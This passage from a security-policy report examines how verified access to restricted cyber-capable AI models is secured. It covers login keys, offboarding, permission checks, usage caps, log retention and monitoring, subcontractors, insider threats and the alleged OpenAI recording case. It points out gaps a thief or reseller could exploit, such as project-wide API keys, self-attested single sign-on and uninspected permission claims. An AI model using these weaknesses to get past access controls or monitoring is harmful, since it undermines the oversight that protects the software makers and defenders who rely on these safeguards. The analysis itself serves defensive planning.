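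API keys also weaken named seats. OpenAI's (2025) general services agreement allows only one person to use each account. But in Daybreak an approved service can send requests with a project's key, so the developer may be able to trace misuse to a project but not to an individual engineer.

### The cost of stricter logins

A security key costs only tens of dollars, but Forrester notes that keys have to be shipped and replaced, are difficult for users with limited vision or dexterity, and exclude people in countries where they are hard to buy. It suggests passkeys stored in software, combined with continuing checks on the user's behaviour. That might suit the lower tiers, but anyone who takes over a password manager could also get the passkeys in it.

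Lockouts are probably a greater drawback. A user who loses every key can start recovery with a saved code but must then wait 48 hours, and a user who has also lost the codes may lose the account permanently. OpenAI's support staff can't override these rules. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) endorses this restriction because attackers often take over accounts by deceiving support workers. But a 48-hour wait is long for someone responding to a ransomware attack.

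These rules apply to individuals. According to OpenAI's announcement, organisations can instead attest that their own single sign-on resists phishing. The public guides do not describe any inspection of that system, so the protection of most seats in the higher tiers depends on the customer's own attestation.

### Removing people who leave

When someone leaves, an employer that uses single sign-on can block all their future logins by disabling one account. Sessions that are already open are harder to end. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes a tool for reviewing and ending them, but the tool isn't available for accounts on an organisation's single sign-on, so the employer needs another method.

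Employers also have to replace any passwords and keys that software uses. Cloudflare had thousands of credentials to replace after the theft from Okta, but it missed four, three of which belonged to service accounts. In November 2023 attackers used those four to reach internal documents and some source code. Removing access promptly is one of the cheapest controls, and it might have prevented the Mythos Preview leak if the contractor had already left the job.

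### Limiting what an approved user can do

OpenAI allows Daybreak members to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Its guides don't describe any check of that permission before a test begins. For a website, a developer could give the user a code to place in a file on the site, as companies that issue website certificates do. Only someone who controls the site could do this. A testing firm would need its client to place the code, which might add a day to a job.

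One of Anthropic's products, the Claude Security plugin, restricts which code customers can scan with Mythos 5. Customers must connect the plugin to the code repositories they authorise it to assess, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. This shows that the user has access to the code but not that they own it, since a thief could put stolen code in a new repository. This kind of check doesn't work for research on a program like Firefox, which anyone may download and examine.

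Anthropic also blocks some work for all users, including verified ones. Fintable (2026), a software company, published its approval notice from Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and the notice rules out ransomware, mass data theft and servers for controlling hacked computers. These blocks still apply when a thief takes over a verified account, because they don't depend on who is asking. However, the thief could use an open-weight model for the blocked parts of an attack.

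A usage cap works much better against resale than against a skilled thief. A $5,000 weekly cap would still let a thief produce two Windows exploits a week, but a reseller who split the seat among 100 customers could give each of them only $50 worth of use a week. Honest users would occasionally need more, for example during an attack, so the developer would need a quick way to raise the cap. An impostor could try to use that process to get a higher cap.

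Two-person approval would require a colleague to agree before the model begins a very risky task, such as attacking a live system. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the NSA announced a similar rule for its administrators. OpenAI only advises customers to name a reviewer for their first Daybreak project and to keep people involved in important decisions. This advice seems to be mainly about the quality of the work.

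The rule would take a lot of staff time if it covered too many tasks. If 25 users each began four such tasks a day and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. The rule would also fail to stop users who collude. Two of the three incident responders who ran ransomware attacks in 2023 worked at the same firm and could have approved each other's requests.

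### Monitoring, and who gets to read the logs

A single request for an exploit reveals little about the requester's intent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, for example when attackers coordinate between accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. A developer must keep some record of earlier requests to find such patterns, but many companies pay for AI services on the condition that the developer keeps none of their data.

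Since 9 June, Anthropic has retained prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform, according to its help page. It expected customers to dislike this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning of "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic has since exempted some customers, who can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention.

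OpenAI is trying a different design, Private Safety Processing. The customer's prompts stay on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software examines related requests together. If it finds a problem, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the alert but not the text. The customer sees the full alert and can share more to appeal or help an investigation.

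This protects honest customers well. A law firm or bank doesn't have to trust OpenAI's staff with its secrets, and a thief who breaks into OpenAI won't find a store of unpatched flaws. It is weaker against dishonest customers. After a leak, OpenAI might need to know which flaws the user found so that it could warn the software's makers, but a front company would have no reason to tell it.

Keeping records for 30 days also limits what investigators can recover when misuse is discovered late. Retention of that length would have covered all of the Discord group's two weeks with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had needed 45 days to discover the group, the ordinary records from the first 15 days would have been gone. Peter Williams sold exploits for more than three years before he confessed, and a 30-day log would have covered only the last month of that period.

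OpenAI's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates for its system. Anthropic has caught attacks by looking across many requests, which suggests that the method can work, but nobody can say how well without knowing how many attacks it missed.

### What approved organisations agree to

OpenAI bans the sharing and sale of Daybreak access, and its 2025 services agreement forbids customers from leasing their accounts. Anthropic ties each approval to one organisation's account number, so an engineer who switches to a personal account loses the extra access. Both rules are useful mainly because they remove excuses, such as a contractor's claim to have thought that lending a login was allowed.

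Both companies leave most of the vetting of individual users to the employer, and Anthropic accepts the employer's attestation that it has the security controls for its tier.

The reporting duties are uneven. OpenAI's biology contract requires a report within 24 hours of any suspected unauthorised access. Under its 2025 services agreement, customers need only report it "promptly", and the public Daybreak guides set no deadline, though individual contracts may well be stricter. It is hard to see why cyber customers should have longer, when Mythos Preview found its first way to crash an unpatched Windows system in 31 minutes.

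Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer's own administrators may also be able to see logs and other information about their colleagues' use of ChatGPT Enterprise, and they can remove users. This gives an honest employer a good chance of catching a disloyal employee, unless that employee is the administrator.

The main penalty in these public documents is loss of access. An individual who turns off the required security settings can lose access to Daybreak and must then reapply. Losing access might ruin a small testing firm, but it would matter little to someone who had already sold what they wanted to sell.

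Criminal law may not help much with the sharing itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the main federal hacking law doesn't cover people who misuse computer access they legitimately have. A person who misuses a seat to produce an exploit may therefore have broken only a contract, though anyone who uses the exploit against a victim commits a crime. By contrast, a clearance holder can go to prison just for passing on secrets.

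### Subcontractors and go-betweens

OpenAI limits Daybreak to approved "internal users" and describes internal work as the work of a customer's own authorised team. It is unclear from OpenAI's public guides whether that team can include a contractor's employee who works beside it every day. The customer may know little about how the contractor vetted that person, but many security teams depend on outside staff and would have to reorganise if contractors' employees were excluded.

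This gap is serious because the best-documented leak began with a supplier. American defence contracts require contractors to report cyber incidents involving certain sensitive information within 72 hours, and to put the same requirement in their contracts with subcontractors who handle that information. AI developers could use similar terms, and could ask for the names of any outside staff who will hold seats.

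Software companies that stand between the developer and the user are another weak point. Approved organisations could use some Claude models with fewer safeguards through the coding tool Cursor. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Cursor's documentation, reports that Cursor helped customers apply but took on none of the programme's obligations, because the agreement was only between the customer and Anthropic.

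That is a normal way to divide legal responsibility, but it leaves practical questions about stolen logins unanswered. Okta's sample included 16 unexpired Cursor tokens. If one had belonged to an approved team, a thief might have gained access with reduced safeguards without using an Anthropic account.

### The developer's own people

Unlike customers, some of a developer's employees can approve an applicant, raise a limit or turn off a filter, and some know what the monitoring software looks for. Misuse of such positions by technology employees is better documented than misuse by customers, because courts have dealt with several employee cases.

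Two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, but Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him. An AI developer that keeps customers' prompts creates a similar temptation, since those prompts may describe unfixed flaws.

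Named seats, like badge checks, can fail if a colleague is willing to help. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so he appeared to be at work. The Justice Department announced the charges in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

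### The alleged recording at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's press release, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. It was hidden in toilet paper, and OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days.

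Prosecutors allege that Alfozan planted a recorder in a room he had no authority to enter. They say he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. They also say security staff later found a similar recorder, along with his wallet and ID, in a bag he had left unattended. OpenAI fired him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors say they have since found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on his computer, many about possible trade secrets. In a motion, his lawyer responds that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

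A judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond in November. Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was due on 3 December. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports a further allegation that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January, and Alfozan is presumed innocent.

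None of the reported allegations involves a restricted model or a customer's account, so the case isn't a leak from a verified tier. If the allegations are true, it shows how long an employee can collect information unnoticed. OpenAI found this recorder within about two days, but prosecutors say the recordings were made throughout September. The complaint cites chatbot prompts about building a recorder, so a log of chatbot use might have given a warning if OpenAI could see it. Room searches, stricter door access and an alert on unusual calendar searches might also have helped.

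### Should AI companies vet staff like spies?

The case strengthened existing calls for tighter control. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said that AI companies needed stricter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. Two years earlier, *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had called for extreme vetting, security clearances and constant monitoring at leading laboratories.

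*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts and officials, includes personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities. Vetting isn't on its list of the ten most important priorities, which starts with a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but they don't link vetting to those companies' products.

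A clearance-like system would find some problems, such as hidden debts or an undisclosed foreign employer. Nobody knows how many leaks it would prevent, and the record of continuous vetting suggests that a company would receive many more alerts than it could usefully investigate.

The costs are clearer. Normally, only citizens can hold an American security clearance. The think tank MacroPolo estimated in 2024 that 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had done their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. A citizenship rule could force a developer to exclude a large part of its best staff, including some who build its safeguards. Applicants would also have to disclose their finances and some of their medical history. Employees under constant surveillance may be less willing to report dangerous practices.

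A developer could avoid much of this by closely vetting only the people who approve customers, change safeguards or read customers' prompts. It could also require two employees to approve each new organisation, keep sales staff out of the decision, and send an automatic alert when anyone turns off a filter. With such an alert, Anthropic might have avoided most of the eleven months in which its biology filters were off on the feedback platforms. These proposals rest on reasoning rather than direct evidence, but they are cheap and don't require anyone to predict who will become disloyal.

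### Few users or many?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how many outsiders to let in. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon wrote that Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a small group, while OpenAI argued for wider access with safeguards that vary by user. Both companies now run several tiers, so the dispute is mostly about how quickly to expand the stronger tiers.

One reason to keep tiers small is that the expected number of leaks grows with the number of seats. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt support managed access, but warn in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that it creates a valuable target whose safety depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. A developer can also investigate 200 organisations much more carefully than 20,000.

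Critics of small tiers reply that attackers also target organisations without early access. The first Glasswing members were mostly large American firms. Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and ports as "trailing-edge organizations", which run important systems but have too few security staff. Many have survived because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI could remove that protection by making attacks cheap.

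Small tiers also give those firms a commercial advantage, because a security company with Mythos can offer its clients something that a rival on the waiting list can't. At first, partners' confidentiality agreements limited what they could tell outsiders about the threats they found. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Anthropic loosened the terms after Representative Josh Gottheimer asked it to reconsider. Anthropic said partners had asked for the confidentiality.

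Supporters of small tiers can answer part of this objection. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, every customer benefits, including hospitals without access to the model. Many hospitals don't have the staff to use it anyway. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so for some organisations a cheaper model would be more useful than access to Mythos.

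But patches don't protect a hospital until it installs them, and it can't easily shut down equipment that runs all day to do so. If large firms discover flaws faster than hospitals can apply the fixes, attackers get more published flaws to exploit. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to pay for suitable tools and engineers who can install them. They cite an American programme spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

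Serving hospitals through specialists would also require far fewer seats. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so two seats at each would make 12,000. At the high insider rate of one leak per 10,000 seats a year, the expected number of leaks would be 1.2 a year. If 20 security providers with 25 seats each did the work instead, there would be 500 seats and an expected 0.05 leaks a year, or one every 20 years. But each provider would have access to about 300 hospitals, so a single disloyal employee could do much more damage.

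In August, Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into security products that defenders already use and offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, while keeping tighter control of direct access to the model, according to its announcement. This seems the best available compromise for organisations that need repairs more than exploits. It does less for independent researchers and small testing firms, whose work often requires direct control of the model.

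Careful checks delay honest defenders. A two-week review uses up about 8 per cent of the half-year lead that restricted access provides, and Anthropic's backlog has made some reviews longer. Some defenders can't apply at all, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. When the Commerce Department barred foreign users in June, Anthropic had to switch off its models for everyone. Each exclusion may prevent a few leaks, but it also leaves some honest defenders with the same public and open-weight models as the attackers.
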